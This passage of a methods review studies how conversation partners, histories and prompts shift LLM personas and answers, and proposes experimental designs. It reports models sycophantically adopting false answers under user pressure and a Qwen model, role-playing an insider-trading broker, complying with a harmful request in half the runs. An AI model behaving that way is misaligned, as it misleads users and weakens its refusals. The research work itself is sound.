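For Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, the probability of the wrong answer rose from 0.09 to 0.92 under pressure and fell only to 0.75 when the user then asked it to reset and answer factually. Qwen2.5-7B's recovery varied by benchmark. On TruthfulQA, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.11, close to its baseline of 0.10, but on MMLU-Pro it was still 0.34 after the reset, against a baseline of 0.08.

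| Attempt at recovery | What the model still read of the pressure | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | Everything | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Everything | 2 |
| System message tells the model to disregard the pressure | Everything | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | Everything | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the dialogue | A summary without the advocacy | 11 |
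| Reconstruction of the facts of the task | The facts only | 12 |
| Removal of the pressure turns | Nothing | 14 |
| Fresh context | Nothing | 14 |

A pair counted as restored only if it met five criteria, including a gap of no more than 0.025 and accuracy no more than one percentage point below the baseline. Some pairs failed narrowly, such as Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, which had a gap of 0.037 after an ordinary reset. But the average gap after an ordinary reset was 0.303 across all 14 pairs, so many of the failures were large.

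Removing only some of the pressure from the history narrowed the gap but did not close it. In five pairs with large gaps, the average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest message, 0.278 with only the weakest pressure left, and 0.001 with all of the pressure removed. An experimenter who trims a history until it is mostly neutral may therefore leave much of the old partner's influence in place.

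Several controls suggest that the user's advocacy mattered. A neutral dialogue left no gap (−0.007), so the dialogue's length was not the cause. Other ways of mentioning the false answer left gaps of 0.046 to 0.165, well below the 0.303 after pressure. When Shnaidman shuffled the letters of the answer options, the models kept favouring the content of the wrong answer rather than its old letter.

The lingering effect of the pressure could be overridden without deleting any of the dialogue. Adding trusted reference information, drawn from the tests' own answers, raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.93 while the models could still read all the messages that had pressured them. A strong persona reminder may work in a similar way. Recovery under either method would not show what had caused the shift.

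Shnaidman measured factual answers, not personas. A factual question has a correct answer that the model may know independently of the conversation and could return to. An assigned persona exists only because a prompt describes it, so it may recover less easily. On the other hand, a warm partner seldom argues that the model ought to be warm, and this weaker pressure may have less lasting effect. The models tested are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

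The histories contained the models' own answers as well as the user's claims. If a model had already said "B" three times, it might repeat "B" to stay consistent, even if the user's messages no longer affected it. Shnaidman leaves this question to future work.

### Editing the two sides of the history separately

An experimenter can answer that question with a two-by-two design. After the switch, the experimenter either keeps the partner's earlier turns or replaces them with neutral versions, and does the same with the model's own earlier turns. This makes four histories, and the model answers the same test questions after each one. The following warmth scores are invented for illustration.

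| | Partner's old turns neutral | Partner's old turns kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model's old turns neutral | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Model's old turns kept | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The partner's old words add 1.5 points when the model's replies are neutral and 2.5 when they are intact, an average of 2. The model's own replies add 3 points when the partner's words are neutral and 4 when they are intact, an average of 3.5. The two averages sum to 5.5, the full difference between neutralizing both sides and leaving both intact. Each side adds one point more when the other is intact, so an experiment that varied only one side would get a different estimate depending on whether the other was neutral or intact.

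The score of 1.0 includes any effects of the topic, the system prompt and the length of the neutral history, so it isn't necessarily a measure of intrinsic drift. Experiments still need to compare it with scores from a fresh conversation and a neutral conversation of equal length.

#### What carries a shift and what started it

The design shows which text sustains the displacement at the time of the test. In the example, that is mainly the model's own replies, which account for 3.5 points. This does not show that the 3.5 points are intrinsic, because the model wrote those replies while talking to a warm partner, who may have caused their warmth.

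To find where the shift produced by the model's replies comes from, the experimenter can repeat the edit with replies from a conversation with a cold partner. Suppose that, beside neutral partner turns, the model scores 4 with the replies from the warm conversation and −2 with those from the cold one. These scores average 1, the same as the score with both sides neutral, so the shift produced by the replies would depend entirely on which partner the model had when it wrote them. If the model scored 4 with both sets of replies, the partner's persona would have played no part in that shift.

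#### How to neutralise a turn

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* carries out one half of this design by replaying the user's recorded messages unchanged and replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In 264 conversations, this raised average task scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match each reply's original length raised them by 0.068, so a shorter context does not explain the effect.

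The researchers also replaced single replies in conversations that had gone wrong. On average, replacing the reply made no difference to the result at 57.6% of positions, and a reply's distance from the final request hardly predicted its effect. If a persona also depends on a few influential replies scattered through the history, removing the oldest or newest part of that history could easily miss them.

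"Acknowledged" is a poor neutral reply for a persona test because ten in a row sound curt, and a model that continues the pattern will become curt too. A better method is to have another model rewrite each turn to remove its manner but keep its facts and requests. To control for the effects of paraphrasing, the experiment also needs a condition in which the rewriting model rephrases the turns but keeps their manner. The two sides of the edited dialogue must still fit together. For example, the partner shouldn't thank the model for kind words that have been removed.

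Even a light edit of a model's earlier replies can change how it writes. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary shortened the typical new reply by about a quarter. The earlier replies in the main experiment came from recorded chats, so the models were copying the style of text they had not written. The same may have happened in *ContextEcho*.

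As in any replay, the recorded partner cannot react to the edited replies, so the two-by-two design misses that part of the influence.

#### Borrowed messages and borrowed conversations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) covered three of the four combinations in *TurnFlow*, but measured task success as the outcome. Their benchmark tests whether a model keeps track of a user's changing requirements, and its simulated user reacts to the model's replies. They picked scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation.

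One of the two models then repeated the scenario using material from the other model's conversation. It either received the recorded user messages one at a time and wrote its own replies, or received the entire conversation and wrote only the final reply.

| Case | Borrowed user messages | Borrowed whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Had failed, borrows from a model that passed, and now passes | 45.8% | 62.5% |
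| Had passed, borrows from a model that failed, and now fails | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Reuses its own earlier material, and the result changes | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The user's messages alone produced most of the effect. But the simulated user had written them in response to the other model's replies, so they were not independent of that model. Adding those replies changed the result in a further 16.7% of cases in one direction and 6.2% in the other. All four percentages are consistent with samples of 48 cases, and if so, the smaller difference comes from only three cases.

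Selecting scenarios that the model had already failed probably inflates the figures. A model that failed once may have been unlucky, and it might have passed if it had held the whole conversation again with a user reacting to its new replies. The control does not measure how often that would happen, because it reuses the model's old conversation or the old user messages. The experiment also lacks a fourth combination, which would pair the other model's replies with the user messages from the model's own conversation.

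Chen and colleagues conclude that a recorded conversation carries traces of the model it was recorded with. In a persona experiment, a script recorded with a warm model may therefore be warmer than one recorded with a cold model, even if the same simulated user wrote both.

### A persona that loses its prompt

The closest published test of persona reversion changes the system prompt and leaves the conversation history in place. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) began with a real incident in which Paul, an always-on agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting from its user by referring to Paul as somebody else. The software around the model had supplied Paul's persona only at the start of each session, so on later turns the model could read the whole conversation but no longer had the persona in its system prompt. It also received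 regular automated check-ins, called heartbeats, between the user's messages.

No failure occurred in 46 tests with the persona prompt present, including an exact replay of the incident. This counted against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion, that the repetitive heartbeats had worn the persona away. The main experiment then varied the prompt and the number of heartbeats. None of the 20 sessions with a permanent persona prompt failed. Of the 40 sessions that lost the prompt after the first turn, 37 failed in some way, and sessions with one heartbeat did as badly as sessions with fifteen. The failures included treating Paul as a third party and not recognising the channel through which the user was writing.

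After the model lost its prompt, its latest exchange also affected whether it treated Paul as somebody else. It did so in none of 20 sessions when that exchange was a human conversation rich in Paul's persona, but in 8 of 10 when it was a single heartbeat. This resembles a switch from a partner who supports the persona to one who does not. But the two exchanges also differed in content, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the sender from that of the text.

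Fraile Navarro put the persona prompt back at the final greeting in 10 sessions, and the model spoke as Paul again in all of them. It also did so in all five further sessions where the prompt was removed and restored within one conversation. A persona can return while the conversation history stays in place, if the instruction is strong enough.

#### Recovery on the surface

When the user objected that they were plainly talking to each other, 13 of 37 affected agents went back to chatting normally. In a follow-up experiment, agents that had recovered in this way were asked, "who am I talking to right now?" One of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept their prompt. The other 17 recovered agents identified themselves as Claude. Fraile Navarro had revised the scoring after the judges disagreed about replies that mentioned both names, but the original scoring gives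 similar results, with 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 answering as Paul.

A reversion test that scored only tone would have counted those 17 agents as recovered. Experimenters therefore need at least two measures after switching the partner, one from ordinary conversation and one from direct questions asked in a forked copy of the dialogue.

Removing the prompt clearly triggered the agents' return to "Claude". This looks like intrinsic drift to the default assistant, but the model may have taken its identity from the remaining system prompt rather than from its training. That prompt was over 27,000 characters long and belonged to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The experiment also covers only one model and one software setup.

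#### Swapping personas and memories

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, varied agents' persona prompts and memories separately. They ran a simulated society of 50 agents, all based on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote itself as it exchanged posts and messages with the others. They then added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, gave copies of 20 ordinary agents either the authoritarian agent's persona prompt or its memory, and tested the copies with a battery of personality tests.

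Transplanting either the prompt or the memory moved the ordinary agents about 60% of the way to the authoritarian one, and the memory moved them slightly further than the prompt. An agent with both would be the authoritarian agent, at 100%, so adding the two effects would overstate their joint effect by about 20 points.

The memory also affected behaviour outside the tests. When Alisch and colleagues restarted the society with two agents' memories and conversation histories swapped, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn on, despite keeping its own persona prompt. This is a reason to expect much of an agent's earlier behaviour to persist after a partner switch if its history is kept. The result does not show how much of that behaviour came from earlier partners, because the authoritarian agent wrote its memories under its own persona and the experiment did not vary whom it had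 met. All 20 transplants also came from this one agent, and memories from an agent with a milder persona might have a weaker effect.

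## Estimating the model's, the partner's and the pair's effects together

An experiment with only one model or one partner can't show how much of the result is peculiar to that participant. The transplants from one authoritarian agent had this limitation. An experimenter who tests several models, pairing each with every one of several partners, can estimate how far each model moves on average, how strongly each partner moves the models, and which pairs depart from these averages.

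### Splitting a score into its parts

Psychologists do this for groups of people with the social relations model. In a round-robin design, every member of a group interacts with every other member. In a block design, as the encyclopedia entry *Social Relations Model* explains, members of one subgroup interact only with members of another. The block design suits experiments in which the measured models talk to separate simulated users. The score of model i in its n-th conversation with partner j is

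x_ijn = M + A_i + B_j + G_ij + e_ijn

where M is the overall mean, A_i the effect of the measured model, B_j the effect of the partner, G_ij an effect specific to the pair, and e_ijn noise.

The following scores are invented but follow the two-pull formula. They are average endpoints on a warmth scale, starting from 0. The responsive and indifferent models are from the earlier examples. The partner accounts for a quarter of the total pull on the intermediate model (w = 0.25), which would settle at 5.33 alone.

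| | Warm partner (10) | Neutral partner (0) | Cold partner (−10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 6.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Indifferent | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

For the responsive model with the cold partner, the overall mean is 4, and the model's effect and the partner's effect are each 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Adding these effects to the mean gives a predicted score of −1. The actual score is −3.5, so the pair effect is −2.5. The same calculation gives pair effects of 2.5 for the responsive model with the warm partner, −2.5 for the indifferent model with the warm partner, 2.5 for the indifferent model with the cold partner, and 0 for the other five pairs.

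It would be easy to read a pair effect as a special chemistry between two speakers, but here each one comes from how responsive the model is in general. Under the two-pull formula,

G_ij = (w_i − w̄)(p_j − p̄)

where w_i is the partner's share of the total pull on model i, p_j is the partner's position, and the bars denote averages. For the responsive model and the cold partner this gives (0.5 − 0.25) × (−10) = −2.5. An analyst should therefore first check whether a model's pair effects rise or fall steadily with the partner's position. Only a departure from that line suggests something peculiar to the pair.

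The model's effect depends on which partners took part, so it isn't a pure measure of intrinsic drift either. If all three partners were 5 points warmer, the responsive model's average would rise from 1.5 to 4, while the indifferent model's would stay at 6.5.

Testing every pair is expensive. *ContextEcho* instead varied one factor at a time, running many models on one coding session and then a fixed set of models on many sessions. This saves money but can miss pair effects. In the invented table, an experimenter who tested all three models with the warm partner, but only the intermediate model with the others, would find that the three models scored the same. Adding the model and partner effects would then predict a score of 1.5 for every model with the cold partner, while the true scores are −3.5, 1.5 and 6.5.

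#### Why each pair has to talk more than once

The squares of the four ±2.5 pair effects sum to 25, and dividing by the (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom gives a variance of 6.25. If each number in the table came from a single conversation, and conversations between the same two speakers varied with a standard deviation of 2.5, noise alone would produce a variance of 6.25 on average, so the pair effects could be due entirely to chance. If each number were the average of 20 conversations, noise would contribute only 6.25/20 = 0.31, leaving 5.94 for real pair effects.

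*Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components* states the same requirement for family studies, where separating the two takes at least two observations or indicators per relationship. For language models, each repetition has to be a separately generated conversation, because a chance feature shared by two answers on one fork would look like a stable pair effect.

### When every model also serves as a partner

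In a full round robin each participant appears both as the one measured and as a partner. People cannot be their own partners, which leaves the diagonal of the table empty, and plain averages are then slightly wrong. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, works through a table of six people in which person A scores 5.4 on average and the overall mean is 4.1. Subtracting gives 1.3, but the correct estimate of A's effect is 1.208. A's partners never include A, who as a partner draws low scores (3.4 on average), so A faced a slightly favourable set of partners. The correction, which *ARRMA* writes out for a group of n, is

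A_i = (n − 1)²/(n² − 2n) × row mean + (n − 1)/(n² − 2n) × column mean − (n − 1)/(n − 2) × overall mean

When each participant has few partners, the participants also look more different from one another than they are, because pair effects and noise don't average out. In Kenny's data, the variance of the estimated effects is 2.112 in groups of four, 1.894 in groups of five and 1.772 with all six. Correcting for group size gives 1.306 each time. Kenny treats the participants as a random sample from a population. Four or five chatbots are hardly a random sample, so it is safer to read the results as describing only those chatbots.

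Unlike people, language models can be paired with copies of themselves, so self-play can fill the diagonal of the table of pairings. Copies may amplify each other, so it is better to estimate the effects without the self-play scores and then compare those scores with the values predicted from the effects.

A round robin also gives two correlations. The first measures whether models that become warm also make their partners warm, and the second measures whether A is unusually warm with B when B is unusually warm with A. A positive second correlation would fit mutual convergence, but a side issue that shifted both speakers' warmth would also produce it. Ko and Geiping's pairings come close to a full round robin, so this analysis could show how much of each pull comes from the model and how much from its partners.

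### The actor–partner interdependence model

The round-robin analysis shows that partners differ in their effects but not which of their qualities matters. For that, researchers on couples, families and other pairs use the actor–partner interdependence model. Liu (2025), in *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads*, writes it as two equations, here in simplified notation:

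Y_A = c_A + a_A X_A + p_A X_B + ε_A

Y_B = c_B + a_B X_B + p_B X_A + ε_B

X could be each speaker's warmth before the conversation and Y its warmth afterwards. The coefficient a measures how strongly a speaker's later warmth is predicted by its own starting warmth (the actor effect), and p measures how strongly it is predicted by the other speaker's starting warmth (the partner effect). The first equation alone has the form of the linear combination that Sanker and Cohen Priva recommend for speech. The analyst uses the same a and p for both speakers if their roles are interchangeable, and separate coefficients for each role if they differ, as with a customer and a seller.

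The model lets the two errors ε_A and ε_B correlate, since both speakers took part in the same conversation. It assumes that effects are linear and that conversations are independent. Reading p as a causal effect also requires assuming that nothing else links the partner's X to the speaker's Y, which is often false. *Treated together–changed together*, an article on couples therapy, lists two reasons besides partner influence why partners' scores correlate. The partners may have been similar from the start, as copies of one model are, or something they share, such as a topic, may affect both. A rival analysis, the common fate model, treats the similarity as the effect of a condition the pair shares. Small samples can also make estimates unstable, as they did in Liu's simulated data with five pairs.

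#### An application to arguing agents

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used regressions of this type in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* to study disputes between a buyer and a seller over a jersey. They gave each agent a personality profile and predicted the outcome from its own traits, the other agent's traits and its role. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, an agent's final score tended to be higher when its opponent was more agreeable (coefficient 3.05) and lower when the agent itself was more agreeable (−2.50). They set the traits before the dialogue began, so the dialogue can't have caused them. This makes the partner effect much more credible than one estimated from traits measured during the dialogue.

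However, an agent's agreeableness also determined how much weight its score gave to the apology, so part of the actor effect may come from the scoring. Claude's acceptance of offers had coefficients of −0.17 for its own extraversion and 0.17 for its opponent's. Only one side can accept the final offer, so anything that makes one side more likely to accept makes the other less likely, and the two coefficients have to be nearly equal and opposite. An experiment on personas needs an outcome that can vary independently for each speaker.

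Even a soundly estimated partner effect can appear without a change in persona. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) sets out three models of an agent that first chooses alone and then with a partner. In the first, the agent goes on choosing as if alone. In the second, the partner's influence changes the agent's own attitude to risk. In the third, the agent keeps its attitude to risk but gives some weight to what it expects the partner to choose. A regression would find a partner effect in both the second and third cases. A fork in which the language model answers a new question without the partner would help distinguish a changed persona from accommodation.

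### Why regression on a running conversation can mislead

Once a conversation is under way, each speaker's turns partly cause the other's, so a regression on those turns can show influence where there is none.

Suppose a model ignores its partner and the partner imitates the model. The model's true warmth is constant within each conversation and has a variance of 1 across conversations. A judge's score of the model's latest reply equals this true warmth plus an error with variance 1. The warmth of the partner's latest message equals the model's true warmth plus separate variation, also with variance 1. An analyst who predicts the score of the model's next reply from these two values will find a weight of 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3 on each. The partner's message gets its weight because it is a second noisy measure of the model's true warmth. If the experimenter had chosen the partner's messages at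 random, their weight would be 0.

Kenny (2017) similarly warns against ever entering the partner's outcome as a predictor in an actor–partner model. If two outcomes influence each other, they should be analyzed with the mutual feedback model instead, which needs further assumptions to separate the two directions of influence.

If a partner's words improve predictions of a speaker's behavior, that doesn't show that the partner influenced the speaker. Nallan Chakravarthula, Baucom and Georgiou (2018), in *Modeling Interpersonal Influence of Verbal Behavior in Couples Therapy Dyadic Interactions*, classified 280 therapy sessions by how negative one spouse was. Adding the other spouse's turns raised the accuracy of one version of their model from 86.43% to 88.93%, or seven sessions. The other spouse's words evidently carried some information about the negativity, but this may be because that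 spouse was reacting to it.

### The Assistant Axis study as a case

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and four colleagues, is the largest study of drift with this crossed structure. They measured three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), each in conversation with users simulated by three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, based on five user backstories with 20 topics each. The measured models had no system prompt, so any drift was away from the default assistant.

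Lu and colleagues scored each reply by its position along the Assistant Axis, a direction in the model's activations that shows how assistant-like its internal state is. To find this direction, they took the model's average activations as the default assistant and subtracted its average activations while playing several hundred characters. All three models drifted in therapy and philosophy conversations but barely drifted in coding and writing ones, whichever model simulated the user.

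This is good evidence that the drift doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulated user, but it doesn't separate the effect of the partner's persona from that of the topic. Therapy and coding conversations differ in subject, the user's emotional state and what the user asks for, and all three simulating models received the same kinds of backstories and topics.

#### Predicting the next reply from the latest message

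Lu and colleagues then turned about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings and used regression to predict the next reply's position on the axis and its change from the previous reply. The latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in the change. They infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position, and they add that the message itself depends on the context.

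Coding requests and confessions are easy to distinguish by their embeddings, and the domains differ in their average positions, so some of the 53–77% probably reflects differences between domains. Within a conversation, the simulated user is also replying to the model. If the model's replies have become intimate, the user's next message will probably be intimate too, and that message will predict an intimate reply even if the model would have written one anyway.

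The 10% figure does not settle whether the latest message or the earlier history keeps the model far from the assistant. Successive messages in a therapy conversation resemble each other, so in either case the latest one predicts a position far from the assistant and little further change.

One of their case studies comes closer to an intervention. Qwen was instructed to play a broker who arranges insider trading. It moved back towards the assistant end when the user asked for explanations and away from it when the user asked about the broker's background. By the end, it refused a harmful request in half of the repetitions. But the case study used a single conversation, with the requests in one order.

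#### From prediction to a causal estimate

The regression would estimate a causal effect if the experimenter chose the latest message at random. To do this, the experimenter forks a conversation just before the user's next turn and draws that turn from a prepared set of messages that fit the conversation so far, such as a practical question and an emotional disclosure. Every fork shares the same history, so the average difference between replies to different messages is the effect of the message.

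To compare the effects of the latest message and the history, the experimenter sends the same set of messages to copies of conversations that have drifted and copies of conversations that have not. If only the latest message matters, the model's replies will show the same persona after both histories. To isolate the effect of the partner's persona, the experimenter also writes each message in a warm and a cold version that make the same request.

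This estimates the effect of one message. A partner's total influence builds up over many turns and includes the partner's reactions to the model, so estimating it requires randomly assigning whole partners from the start. Replays leave out these reactions, which *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* states as a limitation of its own results.

### A complete protocol

The numbers below are one workable choice for a study of warmth, scored from −10 to 10.

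1. **Models and partners.** Four models from different developers play a museum guide of medium warmth. Two further models each play a warm, a neutral and a cold visitor. This makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairings. A pilot study checks that the warm and cold visitors sit equally far from the guide's own baseline, on opposite sides, and that the scores have room to move both ways.
2. **Conversations.** Every pairing discusses the same 20 topics twice, which gives 40 conversations per pairing and 960 in all. Each model also does a matched task alone 40 times and talks to a copy of itself 40 times. Fresh conversations supply the own baseline, with separate runs for each place where the analysis uses it. Each speaker receives the history with consistent labels for its own turns and its partner's.
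3. **Turns.** The conversations last 30 rounds. After round 10, the experimenter forks those with warm and cold visitors. One copy keeps its visitor, one gets the opposed visitor and one gets the neutral visitor, on the same topic.
4. **Measures.** On forks before the conversation and after rounds 1, 5, 10, 11, 15, 20 and 30, the guide answers fixed questions that have nothing to do with the topic. The warmth of these answers at round 10 is the main outcome. Ratings of ordinary replies, a questionnaire with half its statements reversed, and formality, on which the visitors don't differ, are secondary. The visitors answer the same questions, to show whether they have drifted.
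5. **Judges.** Two judge models from other developers rate the answers in random order, without seeing the visitor's messages, the round or the condition. People rate a sample of the same answers.
6. **Replays and edits.** Fresh copies of the guide receive the recorded messages of the warm and cold visitors, to show how much depends on the visitor's reactions. On a subset, the two-by-two history edit shows which side's old turns sustain a shift.

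Luo and Laban also summarise each conversation by the area under its drift curve. The area is a useful secondary measure because it covers the whole conversation, but a brief early shift and a small lasting one can have the same area.

Blinding is never perfect, because the guide's replies can reveal what kind of visitor it was talking to, for example when it thanks the visitor for a compliment. Answers on forks reveal less than ordinary replies. Asking the judges to guess the condition is a poor test of blinding, because if the persona really changed, they could guess from the guide's warmth.

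#### Counting conversations

The unit of analysis is the conversation, because repeated tests of the same conversation share its history. The analyst should average the results within each conversation, then estimate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, or whole topics if conversations on the same topic resemble each other.

The choice affects the estimates as well as their uncertainty. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tested 1,440 edited versions of 237 conversations. The average effect was 0.148 when each conversation counted equally and 0.110 when each edited version did, because some conversations supplied more versions than others. Runs need repeating even when the models always choose the likeliest word. With that setting, the researchers ran 60 of the edits three times, and only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

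#### Fixing the hypotheses

Before collecting the main data, the experimenter writes down the main outcome, the smallest effect that matters and the rules for excluding conversations. Suppose the smallest effect that matters is 1 point, and each model has 80 conversations with each kind of visitor. If scores have a standard deviation of 3, the sign-change test estimates the partner's effect with a standard error of 0.24, and the 95% interval extends about 0.5 points either way.

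An interval entirely above 1 supports partner-driven convergence. An interval entirely between −1 and 1 supports the claim that any effect of the partner is negligible, which a non-significant result alone would not support. An interval that crosses a limit leaves the question open for that model. The same limits apply to drift in the solo condition. The experimenter treats failed conversations as missing data and reports the results with and without the conversations that fell into loops.

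### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the pattern each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. A question mark means that either partner-driven convergence or intrinsic drift could produce the pattern.

| Explanation | Working alone | Neutral partner | Warm and cold partners | Real and never-met pairs | New partner, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the partner | No drift | Drifts towards the partner (?) | Opposite directions | Real pairs more alike (?) | Moves towards the new partner |
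| Confuses the speakers | No drift | Drifts towards the partner (?) | Opposite directions | Real pairs more alike (?) | Moves towards the new partner |
| Returns to the default assistant | Drifts to the default | Drifts to the default (?) | Same direction | Equally alike | Shift remains (?) |
| Follows the topic | Drifts with the topic | Drifts with the topic (?) | Same direction | More alike if they share subtopics (?) | Shift remains (?) |
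| Repeats its own earlier replies | Early shifts persist | Early shifts persist (?) | Opposite directions if the partner began the shift | More alike if the partner began the shift (?) | Shift remains (?) |

Results with the neutral partner are ambiguous in every row, because that partner's position is usually close to the default assistant's. Warm and cold partners are the most informative control, but they need to be compared with the solo condition, because disagreement might make a model hold its position more firmly.

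Some explanations predict the same pattern under all five controls, so telling them apart requires an additional control. Labeling turns with the speakers' names helps distinguish confusion about who is speaking from copying. Changing the topic while keeping the partner distinguishes a topic effect from a return to the default persona. Editing the conversation history isolates the effect of the model's own replies.

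Several explanations will often be true at once. The responsive model, for example, both drifts on its own and follows its partner. In such cases, the analyst should estimate the size of each effect rather than pick a single row.

Sycophancy, which Leins and colleagues name as a possible contributor to drift, also belongs in more than one row. It can mean agreeing with the partner, which is partner-driven, or preferring socially expected answers regardless of the partner, which is intrinsic. With a warm visitor, either tendency would make a guide warmer. With a cold visitor, agreement would make the guide colder, while a preference for expected answers would still make it warmer.

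Equal similarity in real and never-met pairs is evidence against partner-driven convergence only if the measure could have shown a difference. In the shape-naming game, the agents' scores were too close to the maximum to show one, but the human scores had room to rise. Wang and colleagues found that human partners shared wording in about 10% of turns at first and in more than 30% by round 30, while never-met human pairs mostly stayed near zero.
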